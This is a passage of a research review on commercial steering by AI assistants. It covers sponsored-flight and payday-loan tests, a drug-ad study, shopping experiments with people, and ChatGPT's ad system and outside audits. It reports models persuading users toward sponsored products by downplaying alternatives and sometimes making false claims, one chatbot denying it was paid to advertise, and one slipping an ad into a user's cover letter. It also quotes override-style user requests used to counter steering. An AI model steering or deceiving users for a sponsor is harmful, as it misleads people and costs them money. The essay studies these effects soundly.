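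With GPT-4o as the judge, the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials. Only three exceeded 50%, a much smaller share than in the original study. The gap between richer and poorer users appeared in all ten open models but was statistically significant in only three. The payday loan result was strongly replicated. The open models promoted the loan in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models promoted it in all 200.

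The loan figures come from a keyword search that also counted the phrase "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would count as promotion. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and concluded that the rate of such errors was below 2%. That sample is too small to establish this, since even finding no errors in 30 replies is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The promotion rate would remain very high even with that many errors.

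Maier and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the commission for GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it from 10–15% to about 90%. Part of that increase reflects what the user could afford, because $500 would rarely buy even the cheaper ticket. But the rate also rose by about 20 points between $5,000 and $200,000, where the user could afford both flights. In this test the prompt stated the user's wealth, so the reason for the trip can't explain the difference.

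Maier and colleagues also mistakenly describe their intercept for GPT-3.5, 0.81, as close to Wu and colleagues' 0.86. The two numbers are on different scales. Wu and colleagues' figure is a probability of 86%, which is clear from their intercept of 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus. That model never chose the sponsored flight, whereas log-odds of zero would mean choosing it half the time. Maier and colleagues' 0.81 is in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. The results are therefore 17 percentage points apart, and the two teams also entered wealth into their formulas differently.

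### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues then tested what users could do for themselves. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the system prompt as it was. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Request added by the user | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Stop acting for the booking site and be my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
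| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all the flights in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

For GPT-4o, the user's last request worked much better than anything the website did. It reduced the model's rate to zero, while a system prompt telling the model to serve only the customer reduced it from 45% to 26%. The choice of judge made little difference to these results.

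The models could evidently tell which flight was cheaper all along, so confusion about prices doesn't explain their earlier recommendations. This fits the interpretation of the flight results as trade-off loss.

The paper's title overstates the table's effect, because the request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone reduced the rate to 2.4% in the open models, and nobody tested a table without it. Choosing by price works for two similar flights, but it is a poor way to choose a mattress or a laptop, because the cheapest acceptable one may not be the best value. The user would have to name other criteria for such purchases, and the model would have more room to favour a sponsor when applying them.

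A table also helps only if it contains the better product. In the test, the model was given both flights. If the website's search had not returned the cheaper one, even a neutral table would have omitted it. The team did not try the request on GPT-5.1, which had resisted the website's instruction to serve the customer, or on any Claude, Gemini or Grok model.

Maier and colleagues conclude that teaching people to ask for comparisons is the most effective measure they tested, and they expect price comparison services to limit what sponsors can charge. They make an exception for payday loans, because someone who needs money today can't shop around. The same is partly true of someone booking the flight. Users who suspect nothing would benefit most from asking for a comparison but are the least likely to ask.

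### A drug ad before the question

In all of these tests, the system prompt asked the model to favour sponsors. "Ad-verse Effects", published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on November 11, 2026, shows that a model may do so without being asked. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. In some trials, a real, clearly labelled drug ad came immediately before the case. Everything else stayed the same, so this experiment has the baseline that the flight tests lack.

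*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the ad and in 35% without it. The study covered 258,559 responses. In a subset of free-text responses, the models mentioned the ad only 29.9% of the time.

The effect varied widely between developers. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article on a French medical AI site, reports that the ad raised the rate by more than 20 points in the three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. The ad described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it. When models chose the advertised drug, their explanations repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other responses.

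The ads mostly shifted choices among medically appropriate treatments. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs, which limits the likely harm. A patient could still end up with a more expensive drug, but the study did not measure costs, prescriptions or health.

Nobody in this experiment gave ad income any weight, so a company could cause this kind of steering unintentionally by placing an ad where the model reads it. The company could prevent the steering by keeping ads out of the text the model receives. The experiment tested models from February 2026, with one ad and one question per conversation. Like the flight tests, it can't show whether training on ad income would make the effect larger.

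### Favouritism without an ad

Each case offered four drugs, so a model with no preference would have chosen the advertised one 25% of the time. The baseline was 35%, so the models already leaned towards these drugs before seeing an ad, perhaps for good medical reasons or because the drugs are well known.

Other studies suggest that models can favour a product simply because its brand is familiar. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five models favoured well-known brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, following the models' choices substantially increased spending on medicines. Auditors who looked only at how often an assistant recommended a sponsor's product would wrongly attribute this preference to the sponsorship.

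A retailer's name can also affect which ads people see. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Microsoft researchers Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge how well an ad fits a search. They took 2,000 ads for retail products from real logs and replaced only the retailer's name. The models generally rated an ad as more relevant when it carried the name of one widely recognised retailer than when it carried other names. If a platform multiplies bids by such a rating, a famous seller can win with a lower bid even though its ad is no more useful. Removing company names before scoring had little effect on one model's accuracy, except when people were searching for a particular company.

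There is much less evidence from assistants in ordinary use. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a 2026 review, found only two consumer health studies that looked at commercial structure or repeated recommendations of the same brands, and neither demonstrated systematic commercial steering. Tests with invented system prompts can't provide evidence about ordinary use because they query the model directly instead of through the website or app that people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* used these consumer interfaces to collect answers to 117 real shopping questions, and argues that audits of product recommendations should use them too.

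## Experiments with people shopping through a chatbot

A sponsored recommendation harms people only if they follow it, and simulations can't establish how often they do. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested a biased shopping agent on simulated shoppers whose preferences the experimenter had invented, and it acknowledges that a drop in its scores doesn't measure a drop in anyone's welfare. Several groups have therefore run experiments in which real people shop with a chatbot built to sell. In nearly all of them, the researchers wrote the sales instruction into the prompt, so the results show how well steering works on people but not how training on ad income would change a model.

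### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest of these shopping experiments, with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The software randomly selected one in five of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

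Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuading chat:** the same layout, but with an instruction to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
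- **Labelled chat:** the persuading chat with a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books and a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some titles.
- **Concealed chat:** the persuading chat with a further instruction to hide the persuasion.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

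| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference to what people chose. Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book, to 61.2%. That is the share one would expect if about half the participants chose whatever the chatbot promoted and the rest ignored sponsorship, choosing a sponsored book 20% of the time (0.515 + 0.485 × 0.2 = 0.612).

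Each chatbot ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235B), and the results did not differ significantly between them. This is surprising because in the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, some models recommended the sponsored option far less often than others. But the instruction to persuade was more forceful here than the suggestion in the flight tests, and a sponsored novel doesn't cost the reader an extra $750, so the models had less reason to recommend something else.

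### Playing down the other books

Salvi and colleagues then examined how the models had promoted the books. In the persuading chat, the models almost always used superlatives or emotional language about sponsored books and almost never about the others. They were also much more likely to tie a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. Outright false claims were rare, but they were about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books.

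The treatment of unsponsored books seems to have mattered more. The models attached caveats and warnings to these books far more often, or described them so flatly that readers had little reason to want them. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Of the techniques the researchers examined, caveats about unsponsored books were most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of unsponsored books. Fitting the book to the reader's tastes was the only form of praise with a significant association.

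These associations don't prove causation, because the models chose their techniques in response to each conversation. A reader who was already leaning towards the sponsored book may have prompted the model to add more caveats about the others. The effect of superlatives was also hard to estimate, because few conversations lacked them. But if the pattern holds, a check for exaggerated claims about sponsored products would miss much of the steering. An auditor would also have to compare how the assistant describes sponsored products with how it describes the alternatives.

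### Labels and detection

The label raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The data are consistent with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so they don't prove that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues also recruited people for the labelled and unlabelled versions about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable than one within a single round of recruitment. Even so, more than half of the people who were warned chose a book that, as far as they knew, the chatbot was paid to promote.

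People mostly failed to detect steering because they didn't suspect it. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, those who reported bias were correct for 80% of the books they named.

People were more suspicious in an earlier experiment by Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. Participants talked to a GPT-4 assistant that promoted one of two products, then chose between them without buying either. About 61% noticed the promotion, perhaps because a preference is easier to spot when there are only two options. About 36% of all participants would have switched products if the assistant had promoted the other one, and the effect was weaker but still significant among those who had noticed.

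These figures help show whether the fear of losing users would deter a company from steering them. The earlier example assumed that a steered sale earns an extra $10 and that losing a user costs $100. Compared with the neutral chat, the persuading chat led to about 34 more sponsored choices and 12 more reports of bias per 100 people. If everyone who made those extra reports left, the company would gain $340 and lose $1,200. For the concealed chat, it would gain about $140 and lose $400. So steering could be unprofitable even if few people notice it, provided that at least about a third of those who do notice leave. But Werner and colleagues found that people often follow advice they know to be slanted, which suggests that many would stay.

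### Ads woven into answers

Ads can also appear when people use an assistant for tasks other than shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. In some groups, the chatbot inferred each person's interests from the conversation and worked a matching product into its replies. Some of these groups also saw a small "Sponsored" link under each reply that contained an ad. The chatbot used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

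With GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and more helpful than answers with no ads. Some people mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers look better researched. Labelling the ads lowered GPT-4o's scores on every scale, but people still rated the labelled answers as more helpful and credible than the ad-free ones. Each group had only about 30 people, so the smaller differences may be noise.

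When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade a related model's answers to a standard set of prompts, the version with ads scored lower in every category, the opposite of what people's ratings showed. The tasks differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that a model's satisfaction scores can replace people's ratings, as they do in some of the advertising systems described earlier.

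In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Of the 58 people whose replies carried the label, 27 noticed it and no more than four clicked on it. About 18 people instead asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. One person reported asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no.

The clearest effect of labelling in these experiments was on how people felt about the answers. Tang and colleagues didn't measure purchases, so they can't say whether the label would have changed what anyone bought. One participant's complaint shows a different kind of harm. In a teacher's cover letter, the chatbot had inserted a sentence about using Canva, a design service, to make classroom materials. An employer would have read it as the teacher's own claim.

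### Satisfied customers

To measure satisfaction, Salvi and colleagues asked people to rate the shopping session and their confidence that the book suited them, and offered each person a choice between the book and $1 in cash. They offered the same choice again after revealing the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored.

| Version | Satisfaction (1–5) | Confidence in the book (1–5) | Kept the book | Kept it after the debriefing |
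|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4.00 | 3.85 | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chat | 4.19 | 3.84 | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chat | 4.16 | 3.79 | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled chat | 4.11 | 3.78 | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed chat | 4.11 | 3.76 | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Persuasion redirected a third of all choices compared with the neutral chat, while satisfaction differed by 0.03 points on a five-point scale, well within chance. People in the persuading chat were also at least as likely to keep their book as people in the neutral chat. The debriefing reduced the share who kept their book by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuading versions, so some people valued the book less once they knew why they had chosen it. Most people who had kept their book before the debriefing still kept it afterward.

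A company that tracked only satisfaction would not have noticed a change. Measured satisfaction was almost the same with the persuading chatbot and income was much higher, so nearly any positive weight w in the mixed objective would favour that chatbot. If the company would have stopped on seeing harm to its users, any harm beyond that point is proxy loss, even though following a sponsor's instruction looks like a plain case of trade-off loss. The company did not stop because its satisfaction measure did not show the harm.

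The cash offer is a stricter test than a rating, but it is still coarse. About two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that typically sold for $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2. Most people therefore cared little about the book they had picked, which may have made them easy to persuade. The offer also shows only whether a book is worth more than $1 to the reader. Someone steered from a book worth $4 to them to one worth $2 would keep the book in both cases, so the test would not detect the loss.

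Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment had not yet read their e-books. In Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, ratings were excellent until customers learned what they had bought. Salvi and colleagues couldn't check later for a similar drop, because they found after the experiment that they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid participants the retail price instead.

Because the sponsored books were picked at random, the experiment shows that sponsorship redirected readers' choices, but it doesn't measure whether they ended up with worse books. If half the readers were sent to a random book, they would together lose about half the benefit of choosing if they would otherwise have picked the book that suited them best, but almost nothing if they would have picked by the cover. Real sponsors aren't random. They may be sellers with good new products, as in Sahni and Zhang's search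 experiment, or sellers with high margins and poor value.

### Paying more for a T-shirt

Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, measured what people spent in a laboratory experiment. Each of the 265 participants had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep the change. Some used ordinary search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

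Chatbot users spent more than people who searched, even though they reported less trust and found the task harder. According to Zac and Gal's summary, the increase was largest with the steering version, at more than €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. The products had similar Amazon ratings in all four groups.

The ordinary chatbots had no instruction to raise spending. Zac and Gal attribute the increase partly to recommendations that favoured established brands over the cheaper bestsellers that Amazon's search tends to show. Other researchers found a similar preference for well-known drug brands, and it could cost users money even without a sponsor. But Amazon ratings are a weak measure of quality, so some of the extra euro may have bought something useful that the ratings don't reflect. They come from people who paid different prices and expected different things, and a T-shirt that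 lasts twice as long may not have a higher rating.

### A fund that is always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave participants a choice with a provably right answer, which avoided the problem of measuring quality. Participants decided how much of a regular income to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. The first fund charged 2 units on each payment and 9% of the final value, while the second charged 6 units and 3%.

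Someone who invests 100 units per period keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 in the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 in the second, before any market growth. Growth multiplies both figures equally, so the second fund is better whatever the market does. For someone who invests 50 units, the figures are 43.7 and 42.7, so the first fund is better. The funds are equally good at about 67 units. Since attitudes to risk don't affect the answer, the researchers could classify every choice as right or wrong.

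Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. Others first consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, or a person who earned a commission if they chose a particular fund. The table shows how many then chose the better one:

| Adviser | When promoting the better fund | When promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
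| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

This is direct evidence that the same chatbot can worsen or improve people's choices, depending on its instructions. People's own ability to choose gave them little protection. Among those who invested enough for the second fund to be better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the wrong fund. However, the wrong fund costs only a little over 2% of the investment at either amount in the example, and people might check more carefully if they stood to lose more.

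The professionals were nearly as effective as the chatbot at promoting the worse fund, though their group was small. Salespeople on commission already promote worse products, so the chatbot's main commercial advantage may be that it can talk to many more customers at once.

Disclosure again made no significant difference. Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They didn't know which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't easily correct for the bias. A more specific warning might have worked better, although the specific labels in the book experiment had no significant effect either.

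Satisfaction ratings did reflect some of the harm in this experiment. People who used the neutrally presented chatbot rated its advice 4.08 out of 5 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. They could compare the funds' fees, so some could probably tell that the argument for the worse fund was weak, whereas a reader can't easily compare two unread novels. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit. But the drop would be small if a company steered only some conversations. With bad advice in one conversation in ten, the average would fall from 4.08 to about 4.05.

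### Measuring preferences first

People want different things, so researchers can rarely prove which product is the right choice. Zac and Gal therefore relied on public ratings. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, instead measured each person's preferences before recommending anything. The experiment used ranked lists rather than a chatbot, and the products were lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10.

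Schleef first measured 284 people's attitudes to risk and used them to calculate what every lottery was worth to each person, expressed as the guaranteed payment that person would find equally attractive. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by that value alone, while the other gave equal weight to that value and the platform's saving from a smaller expected payout, which is a mixed objective with a known w. By the main estimate, the second ranking cost people $0.57 per choice, a little under a tenth of the value they got from the first. People with strong feelings about risk lost less.

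People partly protected themselves from the mixed ranking by looking further down the list. They took the top item 21% of the time, compared with 45% with the honest ranking. A chatbot that names a single product would make this harder. People also judged the value of the honest ranking poorly. They paid an average of 14 cents towards getting it for the final rounds, but the amount had little to do with how much they stood to gain. If the same is true of assistants, competition will not reliably reward the more honest one.

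### What a direct test would need

A study of quality loss in real shopping would combine Schleef's method with a chatbot and ordinary products, such as headphones. Before seeing any recommendations, each participant would try several pairs and state what they would pay for each, with a real purchase depending on the answer. The researchers could then estimate what every pair on sale is worth to that participant and subtract its price.

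Participants would next shop through one of several assistants trained on ratings and commissions at different weights, as in the experiment suggested for Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. Another assistant would recommend the product with the highest estimated value, as a benchmark. The study would also need assistants that add the same commission to the estimated values instead of the ratings, to separate trade-off loss from proxy loss at each weight. The commissions should come from real sellers, because random sponsorship removes any link between which sellers pay and which have the better product.

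Participants should spend their own money and be free to check prices elsewhere. A month later, the researchers would show each person the best alternative that had been available and ask how much they would pay to swap. This would reveal losses that ratings and returns would not show, such as when a buyer is happy with a $200 pair but never heard of an equally good one at $120.

If the value people get from their purchase has a standard deviation of $20 and steering costs them $2 on average, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. That is nearly four times as many as in each version of the book experiment.

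## What is known about assistants that carry ads today

Nobody appears to have run a study like that on an assistant in everyday use. Outsiders rely on companies' own statements and on audits that record which ads appear. Most of this information is about ChatGPT.

### How ChatGPT's ads work

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. Adults logged in to the Free plan or to Go, a low-cost subscription, may see them, while people on more expensive plans don't. Free plan users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

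OpenAI promises answer independence, saying that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. In the mixed objective, this promise amounts to setting w to zero for the answer, which would rule out trade-off loss there but not proxy loss.

On its help page for advertisers, OpenAI says the system that chooses ads "aims to maximize both advertiser and user value", but it doesn't explain how it measures user value or how much weight each side gets.

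*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises OpenAI's October account of how it selects ads. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and uses them to find possible ads. A language model then reads the chat and picks candidates. The system checks each candidate's eligibility, relevance and engagement, and an auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. A last check can drop an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it. The ad services, models and code are separate from those that produce the answer, so a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the reply.

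This is better evidence than the promise alone, because an auditor with access could check the design. But it covers only what happens during a single reply, not how OpenAI trains the answering model or decides which version to release.

According to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026), advertisers can't see the queries that the system writes, and OpenAI has no plans to report them. This secrecy is close to Garrabrant's remedy for adversarial Goodhart, but it also makes it harder for sellers to notice when their ads appear under the wrong questions.

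### Growth and the move to clicks

At first, advertisers could pay for ChatGPT ads only by the view. In May, OpenAI added payment by the click, a self-service tool for buying ads, and software that tracks what people do after clicking (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI argued that a click can be a meaningful signal that an ad helped someone.

Clicks can also be a poor measure of an ad's success. Deda (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, bought ChatGPT ads for about two weeks and got 1,263 clicks but very few sign-ups. SE Ranking suspects that its likely customers pay for ChatGPT plans without ads.

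By the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns paid by the click or aimed for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Annualised ad sales had reached $1 billion. The ads reached 89 countries by October, and annualised sales were $3 billion by early December.

That is still a small amount per person. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). At that size, $3 billion a year is about 21 cents a month per weekly user, roughly a fifteenth of what Facebook earned per user in 2022.

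Ads in ChatGPT may not yet be worth what advertisers pay for them. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's ads. One known advertiser paid $1.72 per click. One account is weak evidence of typical prices, but if the gap is common, OpenAI will have to charge less or make its ads produce more sales. The second option gives it a reason to move ads closer to the moment when the user decides what to buy.

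### What the trust metrics could detect

OpenAI reported in March, about six weeks into its pilot, that ads had no impact on trust metrics. If the ads had badly annoyed people, those metrics should have fallen, provided enough people had seen an ad.

*ChatGPT Ads Went From 0.03% to 14% Overnight* (Garg, 2026) reports how often ads appeared in replies to prompts that customers of Writesonic, a marketing software company, use to track their brands. On most days before late May, fewer than five replies in 10,000 carried an ad. On May 26 the share jumped to 14% overall and 47.7% in the United States. These prompts aren't a sample of ordinary use, so real users may have seen more ads in March than the figures imply.

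If exposure was low, an average over all users would have hidden almost any reaction. For example, if seeing ads lowered a person's trust by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and one user in 50 had seen them, the average would fall by 0.1 points. Comparing people who saw ads with a holdout group would avoid this problem, but OpenAI did not publish its method of comparison or the questions it asked.

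In August, with many more ads running, OpenAI reported that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". This is weaker than "no impact", since a score can fall somewhat and still be strong.

Better sampling still wouldn't reveal harm that users don't notice. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), by the same team as *GenAI Advertising*, reports that telling models to include ads lowered their performance by up to 3% on certain benchmarks. Participants showed no significant preference between answers with and without ads.

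### What outside audits found

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa conducted the most detailed academic audit of ads on ChatGPT. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. From 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 ads by 191 advertisers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses the audit, and Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the method.

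The ads were clearly separate from the answers, and they generally promoted a company rather than a particular product. Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get them. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an ad by 0.98, so an account from a neighbourhood with a median $50,000 higher had about 36% of the odds (0.98^50). The team found no significant link with race, but considered the sample too small to rule one out.

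The audit can't establish the cause of the income gap, which could be advertisers' targeting or differences in what the simulated accounts talked about. If real users experience the same pattern, whatever harm these ads do will fall more heavily on poorer people, who are also less able to pay for a plan without ads. In the flight tests, by contrast, the models were more likely to steer users who seemed rich.

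Deda's audit comes closer to testing whether answers are independent of ads. On July 23, SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and found an ad under 12,974 of the answers. Of those answers, 3.63% cited the advertiser's website and 4.44% mentioned its brand. If buying an ad also got the advertiser into the answer, the overlap should have been much larger.

But SE Ranking had no comparison group, so nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they had bought no ads. The 3.63% figure could be normal or slightly too high. SE Ranking also sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, so it has an interest in telling advertisers that ads won't get them into those answers. A low overlap can also mean that the answer wrongly leaves the advertiser out, as in Brin and Page's airline example.

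Because users on the Free plan can turn ads off, an auditor could do this better by running the same prompts on Free accounts with and without ads. With about 13,000 replies in each group, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in citations from 3.6% to about 4.3%. It would still miss any bias that training had built into the model, because that bias would affect both groups, as in Facebook's holdout experiment.

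The audit also found that 14.35% of ads were no closer to the prompt than a randomly chosen ad. For example, ChatGPT showed an ad for a clothing retailer under a question about dating apps. An ad like this wastes the user's attention but is unlikely to mislead anyone about which dating app to use.

How often ads appear depends heavily on the question. *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*, from the marketing company Evertune, covers almost 4,000 prompts run daily for four weeks. Ads were most common in prompts about where to buy something or with a price limit, and rarer in prompts about a product's qualities.

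| Audit | What it ran | How often ads appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | 335 prompts across 91 simulated accounts | About 3 ads per 100 conversations |
| Deda | 50,006 commercial prompts, July 23 | 26% of answers |
| Garg | Prompts that brands track, US, May 26 | 48% of answers |
| Evertune | Prompts about prices or where to buy | 72% of answers |

ChatGPT will probably show more ads. Every ad that Deda recorded appeared alone, but OpenAI has since tested placements that show several advertisers together, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. In November, OpenAI also signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

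### How income could still reach the answer

Even if the ad system never alters the answer, ad revenue can influence what the answering model learns, which model the company releases and what text the model receives.

Training on users' behaviour could expose a model to commercial pressure even without ad data, because a model that brings people back also creates more chances to show ads. The flattering GPT-4o update showed that OpenAI has trained on users' ratings and that this can go wrong, though it happened before ChatGPT had ads. Asad Awan, who helps lead OpenAI's ad business, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). If his statement covers training, ad clicks play no part in it, but return visits and ratings still could.

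A company can also favour ad income when it chooses which finished version of a model to release. Suppose that 26% of replies to shopping questions carry an ad, that 1.3% of viewers click, as they did on SE Ranking's ads, and that each click earns $4. A version that settles a question in one reply then earns an average of about 1.35 cents per question, while one that needs three replies earns about 4 cents. If the company releases whichever version people use more, it may pick the one that needs three replies without looking at ad income. OpenAI said in its advertising principles of January 2026 that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. There is no public evidence that it has broken this rule, but outsiders can't check because the company doesn't publish the comparisons behind its releases.

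Suggested follow-up questions could steer people towards commercial topics. For example, someone might ask which running shoes suit flat feet, and the assistant might offer to find a pair under $100. Evertune's results suggest that accepting the offer would probably make an ad more likely. The offer may also be exactly what the user wants, so a high rate of such suggestions doesn't by itself prove that ads influence them. An auditor would have to compare the suggestions given to accounts with and without ads, which none of these audits did. Amazon has openly sold this kind of influence through sponsored prompts, which it introduced in late 2025. These are suggested questions about an advertiser's product that shoppers can click.

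Commissions on purchases are a more direct risk because they tie income to the recommended product itself. OpenAI's revenue plans have included ecommerce alongside ads and subscriptions, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee on each sale and said that the fee did not affect which products appeared. But when several merchants sold the same product, their order could depend partly on whether they offered checkout inside ChatGPT. OpenAI justified this as a convenience for users, and it may well be one, but it also meant that merchants who paid the fee could rank higher than those who didn't. An auditor should therefore check whether the merchants who paid the fee charged higher prices.

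Finally, the ad can enter the text that the model reads. In the drug-ad test, this alone was enough to change recommendations. ChatGPT's separate ad system should normally prevent this, but some features deliberately bring the advertiser into the conversation. Users can ask ChatGPT about an advertised product directly from the ad, according to Adthena's *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026). In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Having just clicked an ad, people have some warning that the agent is there to sell them something, but the experiments with book buyers suggest that this warning may not protect them much.

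Ads can also reach a model through other companies' software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies MCP servers that serve ads. MCP servers are programs that supply AI agents with tools or data through a common standard. A model could read these ads even if the assistant's owner runs none.

### Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic

Google has put ads into AI Mode, its conversational search. When SE Ranking ran the same prompts there, 29.45% returned ads, close to ChatGPT's rate, and 71.1% of those placements showed two ads side by side. AI Mode also cited the advertiser's website more often than ChatGPT did, in 11.53% of cases. This could mean that the ads influenced the answers, but Google has far more advertisers to choose from, so its ads may match the question better and come from companies that belong in the answer anyway.

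Google can show ads above, below and, in some markets, inside AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. It sells these ads through its existing search auction. In January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app, Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

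Amazon's shopping assistant has the most obvious conflict of interest, because the company earns money from ads, sellers' fees and its own products. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) reports that a deal in September lets Amazon's advertisers buy ads in ChatGPT too.

As of May, Meta's official documents described shopping features in its Meta AI assistant but did not disclose whether advertisers could pay to appear or rank higher in its answers. The documents predate Muse, Meta's newer personal agent, so the same question remains open for Muse.

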